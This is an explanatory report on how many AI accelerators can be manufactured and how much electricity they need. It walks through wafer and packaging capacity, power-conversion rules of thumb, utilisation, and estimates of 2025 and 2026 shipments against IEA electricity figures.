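# AI chip production and electricity supply: how many chips can be made, and how many can be powered

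## What has to be in place before an AI chip can run?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google and Amazon also design their own, called TPUs and Trainium. To run, an accelerator must be installed in a server, which is mounted in a rack in a data centre. A data centre is a building or campus with enough electricity and cooling to run thousands of racks at once. It therefore depends on both the chip industry and the electricity industry. Chips are made mostly in East Asia, in some of the most complicated factories in existence, while electricity is generated and transmitted with equipment whose basic principles are more than a century old. The two industries plan on different schedules and serve different customers, but a shortage of either chips or electricity delays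 the use of the other.

### From wafer to rack

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A factory builds circuits on it in layers, through thousands of steps that include depositing material, printing patterns with light and etching. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that can print with it. The factory then cuts the wafer into separate processors. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures the processors for most leading accelerators.

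A processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting for data from ordinary memory, so accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. HBM and the processor come from different firms and factories, and joining them is a separate manufacturing step called packaging. TSMC's packaging process is called CoWoS.

Filling one gigawatt of data centre with Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from the older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory, according to Dylan Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on chips and data centres. On his figures, almost three-quarters of the wafers are memory. A shortage of any one of the three types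 holds up use of the other two.

Server makers then combine accelerators with ordinary processors, networking and storage. They pack the servers tightly into racks because chips working on the same model exchange data constantly, and shorter connections are faster. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 Blackwell GPUs share a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in a data centre without AI. Those figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a November 2025 guide from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. The Los Angeles Times gives higher figures, 25 to 40 kilowatts for a conventional rack and about 150 for a 72-GPU rack, and cites experts who expect Rubin racks to need around 300 eventually. A hall with wiring and cooling for one generation of racks may not be able to support the next.

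### From power plant to chip

Electricity leaves a power plant at high voltage to reduce losses along the transmission lines, and transformers at a substation near its users then lower the voltage. According to the Los Angeles Times, grid power reaches the data centre at 34,500 volts and the chips need 12 volts, so the site lowers the voltage in a series of steps, each of which turns a little of the electricity into heat.

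Some sites also generate their own electricity behind the meter, so it never passes through the public grid. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, uses both methods. Epoch AI described a plan to start with on-site gas generation and add a grid connection as the campus grew. Diesel generators provide backup during outages. In the United States they can't do much more, because air-pollution rules can limit a gigawatt of diesel engines to a few hours of running before the site needs a major permit.

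A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so cooling has to be ready before the chip can run. Fans are enough for a conventional rack. In an AI rack, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a water circuit. Large chillers outside the building then remove the heat from the water. Some chillers evaporate water to do this, while others save water by blowing outside air over refrigerator coils.

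### Watts, watt-hours and the several meanings of a gigawatt

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). For comparison, Epoch AI puts Seattle's consumption at about 9 TWh a year, an average of roughly 1 GW. The city's peak is about 1.7 GW, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). A power system has to cover the peak, so data centre planners work more in gigawatts than in terawatt-hours.

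But gigawatts measured where? Rated power, also known as thermal design power (TDP), is the most that a chip or server draws by design. IT power is what all the servers and networking equipment draw together at full load; the industry also calls it critical IT capacity. Facility power adds cooling, conversion losses, lighting and everything else on the site. In December 2025 Epoch AI worked through these layers for a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 systems. For every watt of rated power in the GPUs, the complete servers need 1.53 watts. Switches and management computers multiply that by 1.14, and the rest of the site by a further 1.4:

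1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

The GPUs account for about 41% of the power the site draws. Epoch AI took the server and networking factors from Nvidia's specifications and reference designs, not from measurements at working data centres, so real sites will differ.

The last factor, 1.4, is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power. Operators usually calculate it from a year's averages, but Epoch AI wanted the ratio at full load and averaged two existing estimates, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute and 1.35 from SemiAnalysis. Patel's rule of thumb, adding 20 to 30% to IT power, gives a slightly lower ratio of 1.2 to 1.3. Nvidia's statement in the Los Angeles Times that around 30% of the power entering data centres does not go to AI implies a ratio of about 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7), because that 30% is a share of total power, not an addition to IT power. An announcement of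 "a gigawatt" may refer to either IT power or facility power.

A power plant's average output is also below its nameplate capacity, which is the most it can produce under ideal conditions. Its capacity factor is its average output divided by its nameplate capacity. A 1 GW solar farm with a capacity factor of 25%, for example, produces 2.19 TWh a year. Four such farms would produce as much energy in a year as a 1 GW data centre uses, but they could not power it at night. Grid operators therefore count only part of a plant's nameplate capacity, called its accredited capacity, as available during shortages.

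Gas plants can run on demand, but they still need maintenance and sometimes fail. According to Patel, PJM, the largest US grid operator, prefers to keep roughly 20% spare capacity. One gigawatt of IT power might then require 1.25 GW at the site and about 1.5 GW of power plant capacity.

### Why steady shipments still mean rising demand

Chip shipments are a flow, so many gigawatts' worth a year. The chips already running are a stock, and the stock is what the power system has to supply:

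load at year's end = load at year's start + new chips − retired chips

Suppose each year's new chips need 10 GW, and each chip runs for five years. The load is 10 GW after one year, 20 GW after two and 50 GW after five. It then levels off, because each year's new chips replace a batch that has worn out or become obsolete. In the long run, the load equals the power needed by one year's chips multiplied by the number of years a chip runs, so with a three-year life it would level off at 30 GW.

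People disagree about how long an AI chip's useful life is. According to Patel, the investor Michael Burry has argued for three years or less. Patel thinks five years or more is realistic while chips are scarce, and cites AI laboratories that signed contracts for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, for another two to three years at up to $2.40 an hour. Deploying an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour. Patel's firm sells to this industry, and its contract data are private. Still, an owner who can charge that price has little reason to scrap the chip.

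Epoch AI has estimated the power needs of the real stock in the same way. It added up quarterly sales from 2022 onwards, multiplied each chip's rated power by the number sold, and multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover everything around the chips. The estimate was about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. The data for part of the final quarter are extrapolated. More importantly, the estimate assumes that every chip runs at full power at once, and actual consumption is lower.

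Retiring old chips also frees up power for newer ones. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, a new chip does more than five times as much computing per watt as a five-year-old one. An operator can therefore add computing without using more electricity, if the old hall can cool the new racks.

### The smaller of two quantities

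An AI chip needs power and a building to run in. The amount of computing that companies can switch on in a year is therefore limited by either the chips shipped or the power and buildings delivered, whichever supports less.

If a year's chips need 15 GW and the sites that open can supply 12 GW, then 12 GW of chips start up and 3 GW sit in storage. Only more power would increase the number of chips running that year. If instead the chips need 12 GW and the sites can supply 15 GW, finished halls stand partly empty and another power plant makes no difference. Unused chips and sites carry over into the next year. A building with a grid connection stays useful for decades, but six months in a warehouse uses up a tenth of a chip's five-year life.

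Applied to the whole world, the rule gives only an upper limit, because some companies have more chips than they can power and others have more power than chips. If one company has chips for 3 GW and sites for 2 GW, and another has chips for 2 GW and sites for 3 GW, they have 5 GW of each in total but can run only 4 GW unless they trade. Companies do rent capacity to one another, which closes some of the gap. Because companies can be short of different things, reports of both kinds of shortage can be true in the same year. Patel describes Google as filling data centres with Nvidia GPUs because it could not get enough of its own TPUs made, while Elon Musk, in the Los Angeles Times, predicted that there would be more chips than anyone could turn on.

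In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked how the company allowed for the supply of electricity to data centres. C.C. Wei, the chairman, replied that TSMC had asked its customers directly. Cloud companies had told him that they began work on power five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. This account is second-hand, and customers who want more wafers have a reason to play down other obstacles, so the lead time is more informative than the claim about the bottleneck.

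### How long each part takes to build

TSMC (2026) told investors in April that a chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Construction takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to the engineering firm Exyte, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took around five years from groundbreaking to production, but the company now hopes to build there in about two, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*.

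Data centres are quicker to build. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, as of November 2026. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gave Epoch AI's range for individual sites as just over one year to about 3.6 years. Patel mentions an Amazon data centre that took eight months. Ostrovsky mentions a 140-megawatt one that Musk's company xAI brought online in 122 days, but xAI had moved into a disused appliance factory. Epoch AI starts counting when land clearing or construction becomes visible, or when permits show that work has begun, so its figures leave out earlier negotiations over land and power.

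Building the power supply is slower and more uneven. Turbines for new gas plants take several years to arrive, and a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). It estimated that around 20% of planned data centre projects could face delays unless these risks are addressed. In a survey reported in the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*, industry leaders said large power transformers take up to four years to deliver, twice as long as in 2021. In the United States, the total wait for a data centre grid connection has grown from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*.

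A data centre begun in 2026 could open in 2027 or 2028. A chip factory begun the same year would reach full output between 2029 and 2031, and a transmission line would carry its first power between 2030 and 2034. What is scarce in a given year therefore depends largely on what people ordered several years earlier, when they were guessing at demand. Factories or lines built in response to a shortage today will arrive long after the shortage appears.

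Data centres and chipmakers also have shortcuts, available at different times. Data centres can generate power on site instead of waiting for a power line. TSMC is converting some 5-nanometre capacity to 3-nanometre, and for several years chipmakers could move production from phones and PCs to AI. According to Patel, packaging was the first bottleneck, followed by power and data centres. By early 2026 the bottleneck was chip factories, because little phone and PC capacity was left to switch to AI.

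## How is a number of chips turned into a number of gigawatts?

Chipmakers count their output in wafers and chips, and power companies count theirs in gigawatts. To compare the two, analysts multiply the number of chips by the power each one needs and add an allowance for everything around it:

power at full load = chips × rated power × overhead for other IT equipment × PUE

The overhead covers the ordinary processors, networking and storage that work alongside the accelerators. The result is the power a site needs when every chip runs flat out at the same time. Two more steps give the electricity used over a year:

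average power = power at full load × utilisation

energy = average power × 8,760 hours

Epoch AI uses the first formula in its database of GPU clusters, with an overhead of 1.82. That figure comes from Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight 700-watt GPUs. The GPUs total 5.6 kW, and the whole server is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1.82 times as much. So 100,000 H100s need 70 MW for the chips alone and about 127 MW for complete servers. With a PUE of 1.4, the site needs about 178 MW.

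### One rack, step by step

A more recent example is Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Nvidia lists a maximum power of 1,400 W for each GPU, up from 1,200 W for the first Blackwell and 700 W for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. The server maker Lenovo rates the complete rack at 135 kW, with peaks of up to 155 kW on some workloads.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
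|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | 72 × 1.4 kW | 101 kW |
| Complete rack | Lenovo's rating | 135 kW |
| With switches and management computers outside the rack | 135 kW × 1.14 | 154 kW |
| Whole site at full load | 154 kW × 1.4 | 215 kW |
| Average draw of the whole site | 154 kW × 0.65 × 1.14 | 114 kW |
| Energy in a year | 114 kW × 8,760 hours | 1.0 GWh |

A thousand of these racks, with 72,000 GPUs, would need 215 MW at full load and use about 1 TWh a year.

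The factors for outside switches (1.14) and full-load PUE (1.4) are Epoch AI's figures for GB200 systems. The utilisation of 65% is a common assumption, and there are reasons to doubt it. The average draw needs a lower PUE than the full-load figure, which has to cover the hottest days, when cooling uses the most power. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimated an annual average of about 1.14 for American data centres that serve AI. This matches the factor for outside switches only by coincidence. Using 1.4 for the yearly total would overstate it by more than a fifth.

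Smith and colleagues also convert the other way, from yearly energy to the size of the grid connection. They assume that data centres use about half of their connection on average, because operators keep capacity in reserve for breakdowns and maintenance. The rack's average of 114 kW therefore implies a 228 kW connection, close to the 215 kW in the table. The 50% is a rough estimate, since few operators publish the figure.

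### From wafers to gigawatts

The number of chips in one rack is on the label, but the number in the whole world is much harder to find. Companies have also become less open about how much electricity they use for AI. Google's researchers put machine learning at 10–15% of the company's energy use from 2019 to 2021, but Google has since called the distinction between AI and other computing "not meaningful".

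*Artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025), published in the journal *Joule*, estimates the number of accelerators from factory capacity. In 2023 and 2024, nearly all the leading accelerators passed through CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process, and TSMC repeatedly said that demand for it exceeded supply. If the packaging lines ran full, their capacity gives the number of accelerators made.

CoWoS mounts the processor and its memory on a thin piece of silicon called an interposer. TSMC cuts interposers from wafers, so the size of the interposer determines how many accelerators one packaging wafer can yield. Analysts put TSMC's capacity at 126,500 of these wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. They estimated Nvidia's share at 44% in 2023 and 48% in 2024, and the share of AMD, its main rival in GPUs, at 8% and 10%.

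To get from wafers to particular chips, de Vries-Gao had to assume how each company divided its share. Nvidia's 2023 wafers went half to Hopper and half to the older Ampere generation. AMD made only its MI200 series in 2023 and only its MI300 series in 2024. Up to 43,000 of Nvidia's 2024 wafers went to Blackwell, and Hopper took the rest. Multiplying through gives this table:

| Chip | Wafers, 2023–24 | Chips per wafer | Chips | Rated power | Total |
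|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere | 27,642 | 28 | 774,000 | 400 W | 0.31 GW |
| Nvidia Hopper | 142,701 | 29 | 4,138,000 | 700 W | 2.90 GW |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 43,000 | 7 | 301,000 | 700 W | 0.21 GW |
| AMD MI200 | 10,442 | 16 | 167,000 | 500 W | 0.08 GW |
| AMD MI300 | 32,774 | 12 | 393,000 | 750 W | 0.29 GW |

Rated chip power totals 3.8 GW, about three-quarters of it from Hopper. Three further steps turn this into an estimate for all AI hardware made in the two years.

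Nvidia and AMD together used 57% of the wafers. Much of the rest went to custom chips such as Google's TPUs, whose dimensions and power use were not public. If those chips need as much power per wafer as Nvidia's and AMD's do, the total is 3.8 ÷ 0.57 = 6.7 GW. Complete servers are rated for at least 79% more power than their accelerators alone, which raises the total to 6.7 × 1.79 = 12.0 GW. At 65% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2, the average draw is 12.0 × 0.65 × 1.2 = 9.4 GW.

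Over a full year, 9.4 GW amounts to 82 TWh. Counting only Nvidia's and AMD's chips gives 5.3 GW, or 46 TWh. The IEA estimated that all data centres consumed 415 TWh in 2024, so AI hardware from these two years alone could use 11–20% as much.

De Vries-Gao tested utilisation rates from 55% to 75% and PUE values from 1.1 to 1.3. The 9.4 GW estimate falls to about 7.3 GW with both at their lowest and rises to about 11.7 GW with both at their highest. This range does not include any error in the number of chips. Extending the estimate from 57% of the wafers to all of them adds more than 4 GW, so the guess about custom chips matters at least as much as utilisation or PUE.

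The 9.4 GW is also an average. At full load and the same PUE, this hardware needs 12.0 × 1.2 = 14.4 GW, so 9.4 GW of supply would be about a third short.

### Three rules of thumb for the same chip

Epoch AI's quicker rule is to multiply the rated power of any type of chip by 2.5, which is its GB200 figure of 2.44 rounded up. The rule fits the H100 well, since 1.82 × 1.4 = 2.55. It fits the GB300 less well, because the rack's 215 kW is only 2.1 times the rated power of its GPUs, although starting from Lenovo's peak of 155 kW instead of 135 kW raises the ratio to about 2.5.

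A third rule, from Elon Musk, starts with the power plant's capacity. Musk said on Cheeky Pint, an interview show hosted by John Collison of Stripe, that a gigawatt of generating capacity can serve roughly 330,000 GB300s. He based this on xAI's experience building its own gas plant near Memphis. Cooling in the worst hour of the worst day adds 40% to the power of the computing equipment, and spare generators add another 20–25%, because some are always out for servicing. Musk's figure is rounded and comes to 3,030 W per chip. In the same answer, he also gave about 300 MW for 110,000 chips, or 2,730 W each.

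The table applies all three rules to a GB300 with its rated power of 1,400 W.

| Rule | What it measures | Watts per GB300 | GB300s per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries-Gao | Average draw of the site | 1,950 | 510,000 |
| The same, without utilisation | Site at full load | 3,010 | 330,000 |
| Epoch AI | Site at full load | 3,500 | 290,000 |
| Musk | Power plant capacity, with spares | 3,030 | 330,000 |
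| Musk, without spares | Site at full load | 2,420–2,530 | about 400,000 |

The widest gap, between de Vries-Gao's 1,950 W and Epoch AI's 3,500 W, arises because the first is an average over the year and the second is the power needed at full load. The two rules imply almost the same power draw for the hardware. Removing utilisation from de Vries-Gao's figure raises it to 3,010 W, and replacing the yearly-average PUE of 1.2 with Epoch AI's full-load 1.4 then raises it to 3,510 W.

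Musk's figure looks close to the others only because it includes spare generators, which they leave out. Without the spares, Musk allows about 2,500 W per chip, almost 30% less than Epoch AI. Removing the 40% for cooling as well leaves 1,730–1,800 W for the computing equipment. Lenovo's rating for the rack works out at 1,875 W per GPU, excluding any switches outside the rack, so Musk's figure makes sense only if the equipment draws less than its rating. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* also gives a low figure of 2,120 W per chip, including the host processor, network cards and a share of the cooling.

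Musk was arguing that data centres should move into space, launched by his company SpaceX, so he had a reason to make their needs on Earth look large. That makes his low figure per chip more believable.

### Rated power and measured power

In measurements, working servers draw less than their rated power. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training*, combined readings from an eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published data from a commercial operator's clusters. Even the heaviest training jobs averaged no more than 76% of the server's 10.2 kW rating, or about 7.8 kW. Estimates based on rated power differed from the measured draw by 27–37%, compared with about 11% for a model based on the number of calculations the server performed.

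The best evidence from a large site comes from Meta. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company fitted 83,000 GB200 GPUs into a 150 MW data centre. The 150 MW covers only computing equipment, which gives each GPU about 1,800 W. With cooling, the total is about 180 MW, based on the site's 60 main switchboards rated at around 3 MW each, or 2,170 W per GPU. Epoch AI's rule gives 3,000 W for a chip rated at 1,200 W, so the same 180 MW would power only 60,000 GPUs.

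Meta did this partly by running the chips below their rated power. Near the top of a GPU's power range, performance rises more slowly than power. In Meta's simulations, lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 W reduced power by 16.7% and performance by 5%. A lower limit also leaves power for more GPUs. The planners calculated that with a 960 W cap, the site could hold about 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000 and do around 11% more work in total.

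The rest came from the way equipment shares power. If every component in one of Meta's 36-GPU racks ran at its maximum simultaneously, the rack would draw 72 kW. Meta budgeted 49 kW, because the GPUs' power was capped and the other parts rarely peak together. Once the racks were running, engineers found that the power supplies were reporting more power than they used, and raised the GPU cap to 1,020 W. Meta still couldn't use 5–10% of the power, because the racks were spread unevenly over the switchboards.

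Meta's building is an older design with no central liquid cooling, and few operators have published comparable figures, so 2,170 W may not be typical. But the figures from Meta, Musk and SemiAnalysis are all well under 2.5 times the rated power. That multiplier is safer as an upper estimate of what a site needs than as a prediction of what its owner will build. If new GB300 sites are run the way Meta runs its GB200s, a gigawatt could power perhaps 400,000 chips instead of 290,000.

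Average draw is even more uncertain, because "utilisation" can mean either the average power a machine draws as a share of its maximum, which is the value to use in the formula, or the share of its computing capacity in use. The two differ because a busy server draws less than its rated power and an idle one still draws some power.

Smith and colleagues handle this by treating a server as busy for part of the year and idle for the rest:

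average power = busy share × busy power + idle share × idle power

They set idle power at 20% of the rating, based on the Brookhaven measurements. Training servers are busy 80% of the time in their main scenario. Inference servers, which answer users' requests, are busy only 20% of the time by 2030, because companies buy enough of them for the busiest hours. If a busy server draws 76% of its rating, as in the heaviest jobs Newkirk and colleagues measured, then:

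training: 0.80 × 76% + 0.20 × 20% = 65%

inference: 0.20 × 76% + 0.80 × 20% = 31%

The result for training is the same 65% that de Vries-Gao used, though reached by a different method. The result for inference is less than half that, and Smith and colleagues expect inference to use about 80% of AI servers' power by 2030, which brings the average down to 38%. At that average, the thousand GB300 racks would use about 0.6 TWh a year instead of 1.0. *From Chips to Grids*, a European policy study by interface, also reports low typical utilisation in clusters with several customers, often 30–40%.

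The evidence for low utilisation is weak. Smith and colleagues based their 20% figure on conversations with industry experts and say that no measured data can confirm it. Some of the same experts thought idle power could reach 50% of the rating, since operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. When the researchers raised both idle power and inference utilisation to 30%, their forecast of electricity use by all American data centres in 2030 rose by more than a fifth. The capacity those data centres need did not change, because the same machines were installed in both cases. Uncertainty about utilisation therefore matters less than uncertainty about full-load draw when estimating how many chips the power system can support.

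### How reliable are the chip counts?

De Vries-Gao calls analysts' estimates a last resort. The analysts use private models and may be biased. TSMC has confirmed that CoWoS capacity more than doubled in 2024, which supports the estimated growth rate but is little evidence for the estimated starting level.

Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips by another method, which provides a check. It splits the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing between chip generations, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides by estimated prices. For sales up to October 2025, this gave 4.3 million H100s and H200s and about 2.5 million Blackwells. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has given totals of 4 million and 3 million for the same period, excluding China. Measured against his totals, the revenue method was about 8% too high for the H100s and H200s and 15% too low for the Blackwells.

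De Vries-Gao's estimate of 4.1 million Hoppers is harder to compare with Huang's figure of 4 million. De Vries-Gao's count covers only 2023 and 2024 but includes the versions made for China, such as the H20, which analysts estimate sold about a million units in 2024. The two counts are compatible, and there is no sign that the wafer method was far off for Nvidia's main product.

The estimate was less certain for Blackwell. The older form of CoWoS had estimated yields above 99%, but Blackwell needed a new form that caused Nvidia trouble in 2024. Analysts at Morgan Stanley expected 14 Blackwells per wafer, while De Vries-Gao chose 7 to be cautious. Using 14 would add only 0.2 GW to the 3.8 GW of rated chip power for 2024, but the difference would be much larger in any later year when most of Nvidia's wafers went to Blackwell.

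The biggest gap in the data is for custom chips. Google does not say how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates its spending from the revenue of Broadcom, which handles their production, and divides that by a price estimated from the cost of parts and Broadcom's profit margin. Converting a chip count into gigawatts also requires each chip's rated power, which Epoch AI could not find for Google's TPU v5p and some Chinese chips.

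Smith and colleagues bought their shipment figures from IDC, a market research firm. IDC's data do not separate custom chips installed in the United States from those installed elsewhere, so the Berkeley estimate counts all of them as installed there. Another research firm, Omdia, forecasts many more custom chips than IDC, possibly because it includes some unrelated to AI. In recent releases, IDC has also cut its forecast of accelerators shipped in 2030 by as much as half while raising its revenue forecast, partly because accelerators are becoming fewer, larger and more expensive.

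IDC now counts future high-end GPUs in B300 equivalents, based on how much processor silicon they contain. The B300 is the GPU in the GB300. This method works better for power estimates than a plain chip count because power rises roughly with silicon area.

### The delay between sale and switch-on

All these methods count chips when a factory packages them or a company sells them, but chips draw power only once someone turns them on. Smith and colleagues add chips to the installed base in the year they ship. Epoch AI's 30 GW covers all chips sold, installed or not. De Vries-Gao allows for some delay by treating chips from 2023 and 2024 as the load in 2025, but warns that companies short of power may struggle to install the chips they buy.

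Suppose companies ship 10 GW of chips over a year at a steady rate, and each batch takes three months to be installed and start running. At the end of the year, 2.5 GW are still in transit, in warehouses or in unfinished data halls. If shipments grow during the year, the share not yet running is larger. Nobody publishes the real delay, and it probably varies a lot between companies.

Site planners face the opposite problem, since they have to commit before the chips exist. Meta decides how many GPUs a building will hold 6 to 12 months before they go on general sale, using the manufacturer's projections, which can change. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, Nvidia raised the power rating of its next GPU, Rubin, from 1.8 to 2.3 kW shortly before launch. If the rest of the equipment scales with the chip, a hall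 planned around the first figure can run about a fifth fewer GPUs than planned at full power.

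## How many gigawatts of AI chips are shipped each year?

Chipmakers report revenue, not gigawatts, so every figure for yearly shipments is an estimate. The most complete public estimate is Epoch AI's total of about 30 GW of facility power for all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025. It covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI leaves out smaller makers such as Cerebras and Intel because they would barely change the total.

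Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* includes retired chips in the total. For most individual chips, the high end of the error range is about twice the low end. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable and the Amazon figures the least.

### More power or better chips?

The world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI research cited by Tech Jack Solutions. That is a factor of 3.3 a year. Some of the growth comes from chips that do more computing per watt, which improves by about 40% a year for new hardware. The rest has to come from more power:

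growth in computing = growth in power × growth in computing per watt

3.3 = 2.35 × 1.4

At that rate, the power needed to run all AI chips doubles about every ten months. Computing grows by 1.7 doublings a year. More power accounts for 1.2 of those doublings, or about 70% of the growth, and better chips account for the other 0.5.

The true share may be higher. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the peak computing speed of one Nvidia H100. The chips alone, without servers or cooling, would draw over 10 GW, or roughly 670 W per H100-equivalent. The H100 itself draws 700 W, so the average AI chip sold through 2025 was hardly more efficient than the H100, which dates from 2022. Improvements of 40% a year for three years would have made it 2.7 times as efficient.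 Older Nvidia chips and some of the custom ones evidently lowered the average.

### Year by year

The 30 GW figure is a cumulative total. One way to estimate the amount shipped each year is to work backwards from the growth rate. If total power grows by a factor of 2.35 each year and reached 30 GW at the end of 2025, it was about 13 GW a year earlier, so companies sold about 17 GW of chips in 2025.

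Another way is to divide the 30 GW among the years in proportion to Nvidia's revenue from computing products. Epoch AI puts this revenue at $11 billion in fiscal year 2023, which ended in January 2023, $39 billion in fiscal 2024, $102 billion in fiscal 2025, and $111 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. The table assumes that revenue in the last quarter of fiscal 2026 equaled the average of the first three quarters, that each dollar of revenue corresponded to the same number of watts every year, and that the other makers grew at the same rate as Nvidia.

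| Year of sale | From the growth rate | From Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and earlier | 2 GW | 1 GW |
| 2023 | 3 GW | 4 GW |
| 2024 | 7 GW | 10 GW |
| 2025 | 17 GW | 15 GW |

De Vries-Gao's wafer count suggests a lower figure for 2025. It puts rated chip power for 2023 and 2024 at 6.7 GW, or about 17 GW with Epoch AI's multiplier, which would leave only 11 or 12 GW for 2025. But much of that count was a guess about custom chips, and the counts for individual makers suggest that the 2025 figure was higher than 12 GW.

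### Maker by maker

Nvidia had sold about 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, nearly all of them that year. With the same multiplier, they need about 8 GW.

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) bases its estimate for Amazon on two campuses in Indiana and Mississippi that serve the AI company Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements indicated that the campuses had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026. It assumes that this was around half of all Trainium2 chips and estimates a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. It assigns 2 million of these to 2025.

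Estimates for Huawei in 2025 vary even more, from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). You et al. chose a figure near the top of this range because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail. They also suspect that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China.

AMD's revenue from AI chips was just over $5 billion in 2024. At a price of $10,000 to $15,000 each, that is 330,000 to 500,000 chips. De Vries-Gao used an unrelated method, based on packaging wafers, and got 393,000, which is within that range.

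Dividing 30 GW by 15 million H100-equivalents gives about 2 kW of facility power each. This figure allows a rough conversion from H100-equivalents to facility power when a chip's rated power is uncertain.

| Maker | Sold in 2024 | Sold in 2025 | Facility power of the 2025 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $102 billion of computing products | $111 billion in nine months | 8 GW for Blackwells sold by October |
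| Amazon | 1.0–1.5 million chips, at least half of them older models | 2.0 million chips | 2.7 GW |
| Huawei | 450,000 chips | 800,000 chips | 1.1 GW |
| AMD | About 400,000 chips | $3.8–5.4 billion in nine months | Probably under 1 GW |

These add up to between 12 and 13 GW, excluding Google TPUs, Nvidia's older Hopper chips and all Nvidia sales in the last two months of the year. Total shipments in 2025 were therefore probably closer to 17 GW than to 15 GW.

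### Estimates for 2026

If power kept growing 2.35 times a year, the stock would reach about 70 GW at the end of 2026, and sales that year would be 40 GW. The newest count supports this only loosely. In July 2026 the New York Times, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026), reported Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million AI chips in data centres, a number expected to double about every nine months. If the chips' average rating is between the H100's 700 W and the first Blackwell's 1,200 W, they need 35 to 60 GW. The trend gives 49 GW for that month, which is within this range.

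Two forecasts for 2026 cover only the United States. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, used server shipments to project in its *2026 Outlook* (2025) that American data centres would need 15.5 GW more power that year. In *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report from June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues expected 21 GW of new data centres. They added up individual buildings and checked the total against a forecast of chip demand.

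SemiAnalysis's 21 GW and TrendForce's 15.5 GW probably measure different things. SemiAnalysis compares its figure with the supply of power plants, so that figure has to include cooling and everything else on the site. TrendForce starts with servers, which suggests that its figure covers only IT power. If so, the two forecasts agree almost exactly at a PUE (total site power divided by IT power) of 1.35. They would still not independently confirm AI demand, because SemiAnalysis also counts data centres that do no AI work.

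If the world installed 40 GW of AI chips while the United States added 21 GW of data centres, almost half the chips would have to go to other countries. That seems high, since most of the big buyers are American. But a world total below 25 GW would leave very little for other countries. A range of 25 to 40 GW for 2026 fits the evidence, though the upper end requires recent growth to have continued without a pause.

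### Do the electricity figures agree?

The IEA's separate estimates of electricity use offer a check on the chip counts, but its method isn't fully independent of them. The most important input to the IEA's model is the number of servers sold worldwide each year, according to *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio.

Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% from the year before, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. The IEA expected total use to reach 950 TWh in 2030, with AI-focused use tripling. A set of slides from June, IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), adds that conventional use would rise by 40%. Those four numbers are enough to find the AI share in 2025, here called *A*:

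3*A* + 1.4 × (485 − *A*) = 950

*A* = 169 TWh

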